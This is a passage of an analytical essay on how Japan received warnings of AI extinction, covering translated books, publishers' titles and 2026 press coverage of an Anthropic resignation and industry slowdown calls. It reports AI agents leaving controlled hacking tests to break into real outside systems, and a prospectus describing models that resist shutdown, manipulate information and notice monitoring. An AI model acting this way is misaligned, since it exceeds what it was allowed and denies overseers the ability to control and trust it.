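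Yamakawa's other reasons are more institutional. People hesitate to contradict what they suppose their superiors want, a habit known as *sontaku*. They prefer discussing rules for a particular situation to discussing strategy in the abstract. Flexible governance, in which officials adjust guidance as problems appear, can delay action on distant dangers. The April 2024 roundtable fits that description rather well. Toyoda had mentioned a crisis for civilisation, but his guests answered questions about AI's benefits and drawbacks by talking about labour shortages, false output, liability for accidents and training data.

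The two officials came closest to dismissing the warnings that day. Chizuru Suga of the economy ministry recalled that experts had once feared printing would ruin human memory, and said that new inventions always attract imaginative fears and grand dreams. The comparison helps with fears about what a tool does to its users, but not with fears about a technology that can make plans. Akiko Murakami, who had just become head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, acknowledged a future risk from the singularity. She then said that people fear most what they do not understand and tend to overestimate such risks, and that a company that avoided AI out of fear would fall behind.

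Yamakawa believes that psychology has the opposite effect, because extinction is too large a danger for people to take as real. Both Murakami and Yamakawa may be right about some people, and the same manager can be too nervous about a chatbot and too calm about a superintelligence. Neither observation helps to decide how large the risk is, which depends on whether people could correct a system more capable than themselves.

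"Dismissive" is therefore a fair description of some of what officials said, but not of the researchers' answers. None of those who answered after 2023 claimed that AI could never threaten human survival. Matsuo and the Science Council focused on nearer problems, a choice of priorities that can still have much the same effect as dismissing the risk. Kawazoe objected to a blind halt without giving an opinion on the danger. Yamakawa fully accepted the danger and doubted that control alone would be enough. These people are known through their posts, platforms or petitions, so they may not be typical. A survey asking ordinary JSAI members how likely they think extinction is, and what they would give up to prevent it, would be more useful than another dozen interviews.

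Yamakawa also attributed Japan's passivity to language. Most discussion of existential risk is in English, so people who do not read English comfortably have had little access to the arguments.

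## Which AI risk books reached Japanese readers, and how were they received?

Yamakawa's point about language needs qualifying for books. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in Japanese in 2015, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017 and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2021. All three explain how a machine might escape human control, but none had the word "extinction" in its Japanese title. Hayakawa, a Tokyo publisher, used the word when it translated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as 超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する ("If you build superintelligent AI, humanity will go extinct").

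The list below covers the main books since 2023. The dates for the last three are when Kodansha, one of Japan's largest publishers, promoted them on its website, and the books may have gone on sale earlier.

| Date | Book | Publisher | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | Nikkei | Containing AI and synthetic biology |
| March 2025 | Yuval Noah Harari, *Nexus* | Kawade Shobo Shinsha | AI's effect on human institutions |
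| Apparently early 2026 | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Hayakawa | Extinction |
| 27 April 2026 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | Soshisha | Exaggerated claims for AI |
| June 2026 | Toru Nishigaki's sequel to *AI原論* | Kodansha | A "third way" between praise and rejection |
| September 2026 | A book on redesigning civilisation | Kodansha | Coexistence with AGI |
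| October 2026 | A guide to AGI | Kodansha | Persuading people who find extinction absurd |

### The first translations

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory Google later bought. In an added subtitle, his Japanese publisher told readers to contain AI and presented the book as a warning from DeepMind's founder. The original covers synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, almost as much as AI. Suleyman argues that both technologies will become cheap and spread widely, so that small groups will be able to do damage that once took an army. Governments could respond with surveillance so thorough that it is itself a disaster. He looks for a way to avoid both outcomes and admits he is not sure there is one.

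Harari, an Israeli historian who signed the pause letter, comes closer to the issue of control. He insists in *Nexus* that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce ideas without a person. But most of the harm he describes happens through human institutions. Officials hand decisions to systems they can't question, dictators gain new ways to watch people, and democracies lose the shared conversation they depend on. The Yomiuri and NTT had given a similar warning about democracy in 2024. A reader could finish either book very worried about AI without reading the claim that it will probably kill everyone.

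Ray Kurzweil's optimistic second book on the singularity also appeared in Japanese in this period. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, is one of the sceptical books. Hao is more concerned with the company's use of cheap labour, water and power than with rogue machines. It is unclear whether a Japanese edition had come out by late 2026.

### The argument of the Hayakawa book

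Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on controlling advanced AI for about two decades. They published the English original on 16 September 2025.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), written for general readers, builds on the reasoning behind the extinction statement and adds a reason to expect an AI system's aims to come out wrong. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Training likewise rewards behaviour, and the drives that produce good behaviour in training may produce very different behaviour once a system has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such drives would kill people because they were in its way or might build a rival. Engineers normally learn from their failures,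 but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. A trade review in Publishers Weekly notes that the two do not claim to know how the disaster would happen, only that it would, and that they blame the profit motive for driving companies to build ever cleverer machines. They call for an immediate halt, enforced by an international treaty.

Many readers balk at being certain of the result without knowing how it would come about. The usual defence is an analogy with chess, in which a beginner playing a champion can predict the loss but not the moves. Japanese readers can think of shogi instead. The analogy supports the claim that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there would be one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the argument about drives for that. A reader who thinks developers will learn to shape those drives in time can accept the analogy and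 still reject the conclusion.

The thesis also has a condition that neither title includes. *AI Ethics*, a commentary from the University of Texas teaching programme Ethics Unwrapped, quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques". They leave open the possibility of safe superintelligence someday, but they think that today's methods are much too crude and that companies will build superintelligence before the methods improve.

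The pair explain why they wrote for the public in *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?*, on the book's website. They compare their position with that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions were possible, and write that someone who thinks carefully about a subject can sometimes see a major historical change coming. The comparison favours them because Szilard was right. Plenty of people have been equally sure about changes that never came, so it doesn't show whether the pair's own forecast is correct.

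### What changed in the Japanese title

The English title doesn't say what "it" is. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, explains that "it" is superintelligence and that "everyone dies" is meant literally. Hayakawa made both points clear on the cover by translating "it" as 超知能AI (superintelligent AI) and "everyone dies" as 人類は絶滅する (humanity will go extinct). Using 絶滅 instead of 滅亡 (downfall) rules out a milder reading, which makes the Japanese title more exact than the English one on this point. It is also colder, because 人類 refers to a species, while "everyone" includes the reader.

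The Japanese title drops the word "anyone". Japanese sentences often have no stated subject, and つくれば means "if one builds" without specifying who. The English "anyone" addresses the argument that a more careful company or a friendlier country should get there first. Yudkowsky and Soares think the winner would die with everybody else. A Japanese reader can work this out from the title, but nothing on the cover draws attention to it. The point matters in Japan because writers from Matsuda to Matsuo have discussed AI as a competition that the country is in danger of losing.

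The American subtitle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", is a prediction. The British one, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", sounds more like the title of a policy pamphlet. Hayakawa's main title is closer to the American subtitle, though つくれば ("if built") makes clear that extinction depends on someone building the AI, which people could decide not to do.

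### How readers met it

Hayakawa is best known for science fiction and crime novels, and it publishes many of the writers who made rogue machines famous in Japanese translation. It also has a strong list of serious non-fiction, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Michael Sandel's *Justice*. A Hayakawa book about machines and extinction could therefore look like a thriller or an important foreign argument, depending on which kind of Hayakawa book the buyer knew.

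The book's exact release date and translator are unconfirmed, and no print run or sales figures appear to be public. The most telling individual reaction came from Kyohei Mizutani, a former technical consultant at Google who works at an AI start-up. In *AIは本当に危険？* ("Is AI really dangerous?", 2026), a list of recommended books for a Nikkei site, he wrote that he had been shocked to find he could not refute the book head-on. His work at the start-up makes him better placed than most people to spot a technical mistake. But he could fail to refute the argument without believing it, and even an expert has few facts to check because the book argues from what a machine that has not been built would do.

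By mid-2026 there were enough books for the business press to sort them into camps. In *AIはすごすぎて脅威なのか､それとも欠陥があるから問題か？*, an essay on three recent titles for the business magazine Toyo Keizai, Hiroaki Sakuma (2026) asked whether AI is a threat because it is too good or a problem because it is flawed. The magazine ran the essay in a series called "The great AI unemployment is coming". Its introduction began with AI job losses and restructuring, then presented AI surpassing people as a later prospect. Japanese writers had discussed 2045 in the same order a decade earlier.

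The extinction argument fits neither of Sakuma's two options, because Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that is both extremely capable and flawed in its aims. Mistakes by current systems weaken their argument only if those mistakes show that such capability is far off. If they show that developers can't get systems to do what they intend, the argument is stronger.

### The case that people overrate AI

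The main sceptical book was *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there. Soshisha published Tomoyuki Matoba's 416-page translation on 27 April 2026 as *AI過大評価社会*, which means roughly "The society that overrates AI". Few Japanese readers would recognise the phrase "snake oil", which refers to the fake medicines that travelling salesmen once sold in America. The Japanese title shifts a little of the blame from the people who sell a bad product to the public that believes them.

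The new title also sounds broader than the book. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their harshest criticism at predictive AI, software that claims to forecast how an individual will turn out, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or an applicant will do well in a job. They think much of it barely works, because people's lives depend on events that no data set contains. They treat generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, as a real advance that companies oversell. This distinction was important by the time the translation arrived, because Japanese readers in 2026 were using far more capable systems than those discussed in the original, which was published in September 2024. Those advances weaken any general claim that AI can't do much, but the criticism of predictive AI largely still applies, because better chatbots don't make it easier to forecast what will happen to a person.

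Narayanan and Kapoor address extinction by describing the history of computing as a ladder. Each rung lets one machine do more kinds of task with less human effort, but no one can tell from one rung how many remain or whether current methods will reach the next. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wary of predictions that a superintelligence will suddenly appear. They worry more about how people will use AI, and would rather protect likely targets, such as computer networks, than try to stop people from getting a widely understood technology.

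That advice is useful whoever is right, since a well-defended power grid is harder for a criminal or a machine to attack. The two sides disagree about whether it would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find a way in that nobody had thought to defend. A sceptic can fairly object that no defence would satisfy them, and they can reply that this is true of facing anything cleverer than us. Neither side can prove its case from today's systems. The ladder comparison can also support either side, since someone who can't see how many rungs are left can't be confident that there are many.

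Eisaku Ide, a professor of public finance at Keio University, reviewed the translation for the Asahi on 1 August 2026. He begins *「AI過大評価社会」書評* by saying that he doesn't let AI write for him, since writing is his living, but uses it to get a first idea of the data before going to the real statistics and literature. He finds this efficient and slightly eerie, because people depend on AI more and more while basic questions go unanswered. He lists four: who owns the material that companies use for training, whether hackers with AI could take over government systems, whether people will lose their jobs, and whether a more advanced AI might rule even human beings.

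The Asahi built its headline on the fourth question and promised a "clear answer" to it. The verb is 支配する (to rule), which the Yomiuri also used for Hinton's fear in 2023. Ide reports that AI will keep improving, but that what matters is how people deal with it and where they place it in society. He then writes mostly about products with little scientific basis, some of which have cost lives, the exploitation of workers in AI development, and companies that try to turn regulation into a barrier against competitors. He concludes that AI has no power to decide its own future, which depends on the morals and good sense of the people who use it.

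This is a good answer to the questions about copyright, hacking and employment, which all depend on choices people can still make. On the fourth question, whether AI could come to dominate people, it assumes what is in dispute, because a machine that ruled people would have taken those choices away. Ide had to describe a whole book in a short newspaper review, but he told Asahi readers that AI can't decide its own future without explaining how anyone knows this or whether it will stay true.

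### Three Japanese books from Kodansha

Kodansha promoted three books by Japanese authors between June and October. Only the September book explicitly responds to the book Hayakawa published, though all three look like a national reply to the warnings. The evidence on them is mostly promotional material, which shows how Kodansha presented the arguments but not how well the authors defend them.

The June book is by Toru Nishigaki, an information scholar and emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo. The blurb accompanying Natsuki Miyamoto's review, *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* ("Will generative AI bring us happiness?", 2026), says the book follows his *AI原論* ("Principles of AI") after eight years and points to a "third way" that neither simply affirms nor rejects AI. The publisher says conversational AI has spread so explosively that there is no going back.

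Nishigaki's earlier book, *AI Genron*, subtitled "God's rule and human freedom", helps to explain what the third way might rest on. In an academic review, Katsuya Yamamoto places the book amid hopes for productivity and fears of unemployment and surveillance, and writes that Nishigaki asks what AI is and what it can and cannot do, from both technical and philosophical perspectives. Nishigaki has long held that living things make their own rules as they live, while machines follow rules that came from outside. On this view, a computer is never fully autonomous, and the singularity looks like a religious hope for an all-knowing being, expressed in technical terms.

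If Nishigaki is right, an AI will never want anything in the way an animal does. This is a strong reply to stories about machines that become conscious and resent their masters, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires only a system that reliably steers events towards some outcome. A shogi program can win without having a life of its own to defend. An AI could likewise get all its aims from outside, through training, and be just as hard to stop. The first thing to look for in Nishigaki's new book is whether he addresses this version of the argument. His publisher presents the book as a response to the spread of chatbots, not to predictions of extinction.

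The September book is the direct reply. In the blurb on Aki Nakano's review page, *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* ("Superintelligence will not destroy humanity", 2026), Kodansha puts the phrase "humanity will go extinct through superintelligent AI" in quotation marks, denies it, and says it is time to "redesign" civilisation. The wording is so close to Hayakawa's title that the publisher probably expected buyers to recognise it. The book is for decision-makers in every field and covers basic knowledge, the future of civilisation, and strategy and policy for Japan. Its author tries to devise a principle by which people and AGI can live together.

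When Kodansha borrowed the phrase, it dropped the condition, turning a warning about what would follow *if* someone built superintelligence into a forecast of what superintelligence will do. Readers who see only the forecast can believe it or not, but they no longer see that not building superintelligence is an option. The noun also changed, from 絶滅 in the blurb to the looser 滅亡 in the headline, though this may not have been deliberate.

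Yamakawa also wants coexistence, but because of the danger, whereas Kodansha denies the danger and presents coexistence as the task that remains. The main difficulty with Yamakawa's plan applies here too. Readers should expect the book's author to explain what would make an AGI keep to the principle, because otherwise the redesign would begin only after the point at which Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone dies.

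By October Kodansha was selling a book to the opposite audience. Its editor's recommendation, *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ* (2026), addresses people who think "Human extinction from AI? Don't be absurd". It opens with two warnings from early September, one at the United Nations and one from a researcher leaving Anthropic, and presents the book as a thorough explanation of AGI for the ten years that will decide humanity's future. The neuroscientist Kenichiro Mogi, the business writer Shu Yamaguchi and the engineer and politician Takahiro Anno recommend the book. The editor uses the warnings as a reason to take AGI seriously, but a reader could want an explanation of AGI without accepting that it will kill anyone.

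The two promotions were six weeks apart. The books had different authors and editors, and both must have been under way well before September, so the contrast doesn't show that Kodansha changed its position after that month's warnings. The sales pitch opened differently in October, when an editor could assume that readers had heard of AI extinction and that many found it ridiculous.

### What sales, reviews and blurbs can show

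MIRI's plans for the English edition show that sales are only a loose measure of belief. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Rob Bensinger asked supporters to order copies early, buy more for friends and think of ways to promote the book. He estimated that 10,000 advance orders would probably make it a bestseller and 20,000 almost certainly would. There was nothing underhand about this, and he told people that bulk orders would not help. But a place on the bestseller list would partly measure how well MIRI had organised people who already agreed. The American publisher's claim that the book became a bestseller is therefore weak evidence about American opinion, and it would show nothing about Japanese opinion even if Hayakawa printed it on the Japanese cover.

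Bensinger also gave a more useful test, based on two obstacles to a response. He thought that too few people knew of the danger, and that some who did were afraid of looking silly if they mentioned it. A book can help with the second problem even among people who reject its conclusion, because it makes the subject respectable enough to argue about. Kodansha's blurbs are decent evidence that this had begun to happen in Japan, since a publisher doesn't use its few lines of sales copy to contradict a claim that customers have never heard of. But the October headline shows that the editor still expected many customers to laugh.

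The AI books that sold well by late 2026 were not necessarily warnings. On 3 November the Asahi's column on popular books covered *ヒトとAI* ("Humans and AI") by Daisuke Okanohara, a co-founder of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. According to *岡野原大輔「ヒトとＡＩ」* (2026), Okanohara compares AI with human intelligence and cognition as biological facts, and writes ヒト in katakana, as Japanese does when referring to *Homo sapiens* as a species. The column's headline, "what it can do and what it can't", is nearly the same as the subtitle of *AI過大評価社会*. One column can't establish a trend, but buyers of either book were looking for an explanation of AI's abilities, perhaps out of fear, for work or out of curiosity.

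Reviews have a different bias. An editor chooses the book and the reviewer, so Ide's page shows what the Asahi considered worth reviewing and what one economist thought of it. His approval of the sceptics and Mizutani's shock are not enough to show that Japan was divided. Books also don't reach everyone who follows the subject. *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』* (2026), a column on predictions of AI doom on the technology site WirelessWire, took a documentary film as its starting point.

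Researchers could learn more about what readers believe by asking people who finished the Hayakawa book, and people who bought it but gave up, how likely they think extinction is. They would need sales data to find out how large each group is, and a survey of the general public to find out how unusual the two groups are.

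## How did Japan react when AI company insiders raised the alarm in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He warned that the race to build superintelligence could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Japanese readers had already met such warnings from famous professors in 2023 and in the Hayakawa translation earlier in 2026. The September warnings came from people who built the systems, some of which had just broken into other organisations' computers.

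### The events as they reached Japan

Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's daily paper, covered the resignation on 11 September in *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (2026) ("'Superintelligent' AI 'will bring about humanity's downfall'"). It reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His work included pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He accused both companies of rushing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He predicted that the technology would soon pass human intelligence, hack everything, transform every field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that AI developers feel it could kill everyone by the end of the 2020s, and suggested that restraining the race might take a measure as strong as a temporary ban on development.

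Coxon gave Japanese readers a mechanism, a date and a policy, none of which were in the extinction statement. A newspaper could therefore print an argument as well as a warning without interviewing anybody.

The American business site Semafor also reported the resignation, adding in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) that one of Coxon's colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. This was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose estimate covers the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Akahata reported that Hubinger backed Coxon but left out the figure, which is alarming, though a reader can ask how he arrived at it.

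Amodei published his call to slow AI development on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported for Axios that Amodei expected swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to be capable of taking over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call almost at once. By 9:30 the next morning in Japan, AFPBB News had reported the call and both endorsements in *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026).

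Anthropic had raised the idea of slower AI development in June, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed to one and the agreement could be enforced. By September, the company had to respond to a resignation, and the hacking incidents had made the danger easier to imagine.

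Those incidents take up a good part of TV Asahi's *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026) ("'AI will become uncontrollable': the brake its developers have begun to press"). In July, an OpenAI agent left a controlled test of its hacking skills and entered a real outside system. A series of cases had also come to light in which Anthropic's models improperly entered outside systems during tests. TV Asahi calls this 暴走 (running out of control) and says it is already a reality.

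Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese technology group that has invested in OpenAI, fell 13% in Tokyo on Monday 14 September, according to ifeng's *AI加速与减速之争* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg. Investors worried that the argument for a slowdown would lead AI companies to spend less on chips and data centres, although Amodei had insisted that controlling the pace did not mean cutting investment. The fall is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone in Tokyo believed the extinction warnings, but it gave Japanese business editors a domestic reason to follow an argument among American companies.

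At the end of the month, reporters learned that Anthropic planned to warn buyers of its shares that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning was in its prospectus, the document that sets out a company's business and risks before a public sale of shares. It described risks including models that resist being shut down and manipulate information. The Straits Times reported that the company also acknowledged that models can behave unexpectedly and can notice when people are monitoring them, which makes their safety hard to assess. AFPBB News reported the warning to Japanese readers on 29 September in *米アンソロピック、IPO目論見書でAIの「人類壊滅リスク」警告* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

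### Who reported it, and in what words

Akahata's report on Coxon is short and factual, and everyone in it works in the British or American AI industry or in American politics. The party's paper had an obvious chance to attack big technology companies, but it mostly left the criticism to Coxon. On 15 September it reported Amodei's call to slow AI development in *ＡＩ開発 減速呼び掛け* (2026), under the subheading "beyond human control".

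The editors made Coxon sound more certain than he was. They quoted him as saying that developers feel AI *could* kill everyone, but wrote in the headline and opening sentence that superintelligence would bring about humanity's downfall. Quotation marks in the headline did show that this was someone else's claim.

TV Asahi's piece, written by its New York bureau chief, is the clearest example of original Japanese reporting. The bureau chief writes that an engineer who built AI left because he could not take responsibility for it, and calls this fact "weighty". The explanation of the danger is also better than most: AI now speeds up its own development, so each system helps to produce a stronger one, and progress no longer follows the pace people had planned for.

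The second half of the piece explains why slowing down is hard. A company that slows alone loses to its competitors, and a country that slows may lose to China, in military power as well as in business. President Trump had responded that he worried more about failing to win. The bureau chief concludes that people should slow down now to gain time, which is a stronger recommendation than Japanese news reports usually make. It doesn't follow easily from the dilemma, because the article doesn't explain how competitors could slow down together. The article also doesn't mention what Japan might do. Earlier Japanese writers on 2045 had worried constantly about Japan's place in the race, but TV Asahi presented it as a contest between America and China.

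On 6 October, Toyo Keizai published a long article on the subject by Munenori Taniguchi (2026), in a series on technology and cybersecurity. Its headline, *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* ("'AI will destroy us': where the AI slowdown argument that began with a famous researcher's warning now stands"), uses AI開発減速論 ("the AI slowdown argument") as the name of an established debate. In the introduction, the magazine asked how to balance safety and competition now that America, China, Europe and the United Nations were involved. Earlier in the year it had introduced AI to its business readers through job losses, but this article opened with the destruction of humanity and then turned to geopolitics.

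According to Taniguchi's headline, the debate began with Coxon. Kodansha's October sales copy had also mentioned a warning at the United Nations, apparently at the Human Rights Council on 7 September, the day before Coxon's post. That warning is unconfirmed, and a publisher's promotion is poor evidence of what a speaker told the Council. Neither Akahata's report on Coxon nor TV Asahi's article mentions it, so it doesn't seem to have prompted the Japanese coverage.

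The most direct discussion of whether the danger is real appeared in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, in an article translated from the American edition. *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI destroy humanity?") was published on 23 September, five days after the original. In it, Grace Huckins (2026) and a colleague, Will Douglas Heaven, answered questions from the American edition's subscribers. Asked "Am I going to die?", Huckins replied that everyone does eventually, and that AI could well be the cause for some, since AI-equipped drones already kill people in Ukraine. Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everybody, but thought the people who had warned of this for years should be taken seriously, because they had been uncomfortably accurate about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to make it behave as intended.

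Heaven ruled out human extinction but no longer found an attack by swarms of agents on vital infrastructure so far-fetched, and considered a pathogen designed by AI or an economic collapse possible though improbable. Japanese readers saw two informed journalists disagree over extinction while agreeing that AI might kill a great many people. Huckins's argument from past forecasts is a reason to pay attention to the pessimists, but correctly predicting how fast a technology will improve doesn't guarantee correctly predicting where it will lead.

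GIGAZINE, which had reported the extinction statement within a day in 2023, again supplied much of the detail. In a WirelessWire column of 7 October, the writer and translator yomoyomo linked to at least seven GIGAZINE articles, published between 22 July and 30 September, on the hacking incidents, the other company heads' agreement with Amodei and the prospectus. The column also had four links to WIRED's Japanese edition. Although the facts still came mostly from American reporters, a Japanese columnist could now follow the story almost day by day without reading English. This was a real change from when Yamakawa blamed language for Japan's passivity.

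It is unclear how NHK and the Nikkei, Asahi and Yomiuri newspapers covered the alarm, as it is for the 2023 warnings. The Mainichi published at least one article, on 17 September, which yomoyomo cites for the idea that the companies wanted to block their rivals. TV Asahi is a separate company from the Asahi newspaper, so its bureau chief's appeal for a brake is not evidence of the newspaper's view.

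The choice of words for the danger was as varied as in 2023:

| Outlet | Date | Japanese wording | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akahata | 11 September | 人類滅亡招く | brings about humanity's downfall |
| TV Asahi | 15 September | 人類を絶滅させる可能性 | may make humanity extinct |
| Huckins | 23 September | 人類を滅ぼすのか | will it destroy humanity? |
| AFPBB News | 29 September | 人類壊滅リスク | risk of humanity's devastation |
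| Taniguchi | 6 October | 私たちを滅ぼす | will destroy us |

Only TV Asahi used 絶滅 (extinction) in these phrases. AFPBB News used 壊滅 (devastation), which Japanese newspapers often use to describe towns after an earthquake. In the text it wrote of a "devastating risk" and added "a risk that threatens existence" in brackets, as if the second phrase explained the first. In English, Anthropic wrote "catastrophic *or* existential", which are two different things because people can recover from a catastrophe.

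On this evidence, Japan produced more writing about the danger in 2026 than in 2023, when the only known coverage was GIGAZINE's summary and a translated agency report. By October a bureau chief, a business writer, a columnist and other commentators had written about it. Some of the difference may come from which articles are easy to find, since newspaper archives might contain interviews from 2023 that nobody has collected. The coverage still included few Japanese experts. Neither Akahata nor TV Asahi quoted anyone in Japan, including the extinction statement's signatories there.

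### The suspicion that the warnings were sales talk

The sharpest Japanese comment came from yomoyomo and was about motive. yomoyomo had recently watched a Netflix documentary in which Amodei tells the director, Daniel Roher, that this train will not stop and that anyone who stands in front of it will get run over. Yet in September Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and his rivals agreed. yomoyomo found Amodei's call brazen and the events around it hard to take at face value.

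Amodei's two positions are easier to reconcile than yomoyomo allows. Someone who thinks no single person can stop AI development may still ask all the companies to slow down together. But yomoyomo suspected that the company heads knew the race would continue and were promoting their own interests. Stricter regulation could keep later entrants out of the market, and an agreement among the leading American companies might amount to a cartel. Some critics believed Altman had long used the promise of AGI to keep investors interested, and a warning of extinction could do the same by implying that the product was immensely powerful.

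yomoyomo was not dismissing the risk of accidents. The column lists one break-in after another, including an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government health insurance site, which the company reported 84 days later. After so many incidents, yomoyomo felt too numb to be surprised by talk of human extinction.

Much of this scepticism had come from abroad by the same routes as the warnings. The column's link for "sales talk" leads to an American newsletter, and its link for "cartel" leads to WIRED's Japanese edition. American critics had accused Anthropic of "doom marketing" well before September, as Bloomberg noted in June. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), another translation, called the companies' sudden agreement unnatural and asked whether they were trying to limit the risk or deal with their own problems. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026),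 a Conversation article carried by EconoTimes, asked in mid-September whether the plan was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

Masayuki Hatta, a Yahoo! News expert contributor whom yomoyomo quotes at length, made a more careful argument about the prospectus. Companies must disclose risks to investors, and doing so may also protect them in future lawsuits, so the passage on existential risk can't prove that Anthropic takes safety seriously. Hatta asked why a company that admits the danger keeps developing the technology and sells shares to raise as much as $100 billion. Amodei had called in September for a coordinated slowdown, but Hatta could not confirm that Anthropic itself had since taken any specific step.

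A warning can serve the person who gives it and still be true. A firm that builds flood defences profits when people fear floods, but that doesn't change the risk of a flood. A motive for giving a warning therefore doesn't refute it, though it does make the warning weaker evidence. If Amodei would have said the same thing whether or not he believed it, the public can't learn anything about the danger from his warning and needs other grounds for a judgement.

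Motives also differ between warnings. Coxon gave up his job and accused his former employer of irresponsibility, so sales talk is a poor explanation for his warning, even if the warning is wrong. It is a better explanation for Amodei's, since he runs the company that was about to sell shares.

Even there the evidence is mixed. Anthropic told prospective investors that it could not easily assess the safety of its own models and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement. But the warnings did not frighten investors away. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and that the price closed 17% higher that day. The share price doesn't show whether buyers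 took the warning as proof of a powerful product or ignored it because the company was growing so fast.

The idea that the company wanted a barrier against rivals has more substance. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. That law exists partly to stop the leading firms in an industry from agreeing to produce less. But the request is consistent with either motive, because TV Asahi's bureau chief had explained that a company that fears for humanity would also ask for this, since it would lose to its rivals if it slowed down alone.

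The public could learn more from the terms of an agreement than from the request. Limits that apply only to the most capable systems would affect Anthropic and OpenAI first, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly hurt newcomers. It would also help to know who checks compliance. Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. A company that only wanted to keep out rivals would gain little from letting outsiders inspect its work, though the value of the promise depends on what the evaluators can publish and whether they can stop anything. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) makes the general point in its headline that putting an agreement into practice is harder than reaching one.

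Hatta's point about legal protection is partly right. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing, including a warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace the directors. Lawyers who write disclosures that long are trying to be thorough, so the inclusion of any one risk is weak evidence of what the company believes. But routine caution doesn't fully explain the extinction warning, because other companies have not routinely warned that their industry might end humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, wrote that the filing contained some of the most extreme risk factors ever to appear in a public offering.

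It is also hard for a warning to serve as both legal protection and sales talk. A company includes a legal warning so that investors who lose money can't complain that nobody told them, whereas an advertisement is meant to make them buy. One sentence could do both for different readers, but a critic who makes both accusations should explain which readers responded in which way.

Hatta's question about why Anthropic continues is the hardest to dismiss. The company's prospectus answered partly that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. TV Asahi had described the same dilemma, but Anthropic gave it as a reason to go faster. ifeng reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, responded unsympathetically in September. He said companies need nobody's permission to refrain from building superintelligence, and that making regulation a condition of doing so looked like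 extortion. His argument assumes that it is useful for one company to stop while others carry on. Anthropic would lose its influence over the technology if it stopped, but keeping that influence doesn't excuse everything it does in the meantime.

Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in the same article that Anthropic would show it was really slowing down if it postponed its listing or announced six months without pretraining. It did not postpone the listing. Pretraining is the better measure, since a company can sell shares and still train its next model more slowly, and even a pause shorter than six months would have some value. Hatta wrote within about a month of Amodei's call, which was too early to conclude that no such step would come.

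The break-ins are the most useful evidence for people in Japan who trust neither the companies nor their critics. Companies have reasons to hide them, and yomoyomo notes that Google kept quiet about one involving its Gemini model. The break-ins show that AI agents can leave a test and enter real systems without being asked to. A sceptical article in MIT Technology Review argued that the incidents pointed to defective models whose training had failed, not to models that were too clever. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a break-in as the first stage of a takeover. It is less reassuring as an answer to Coxon, because he expects companies to build much more capable systems before they learn to train them properly.

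### AI anxiety and a post on X

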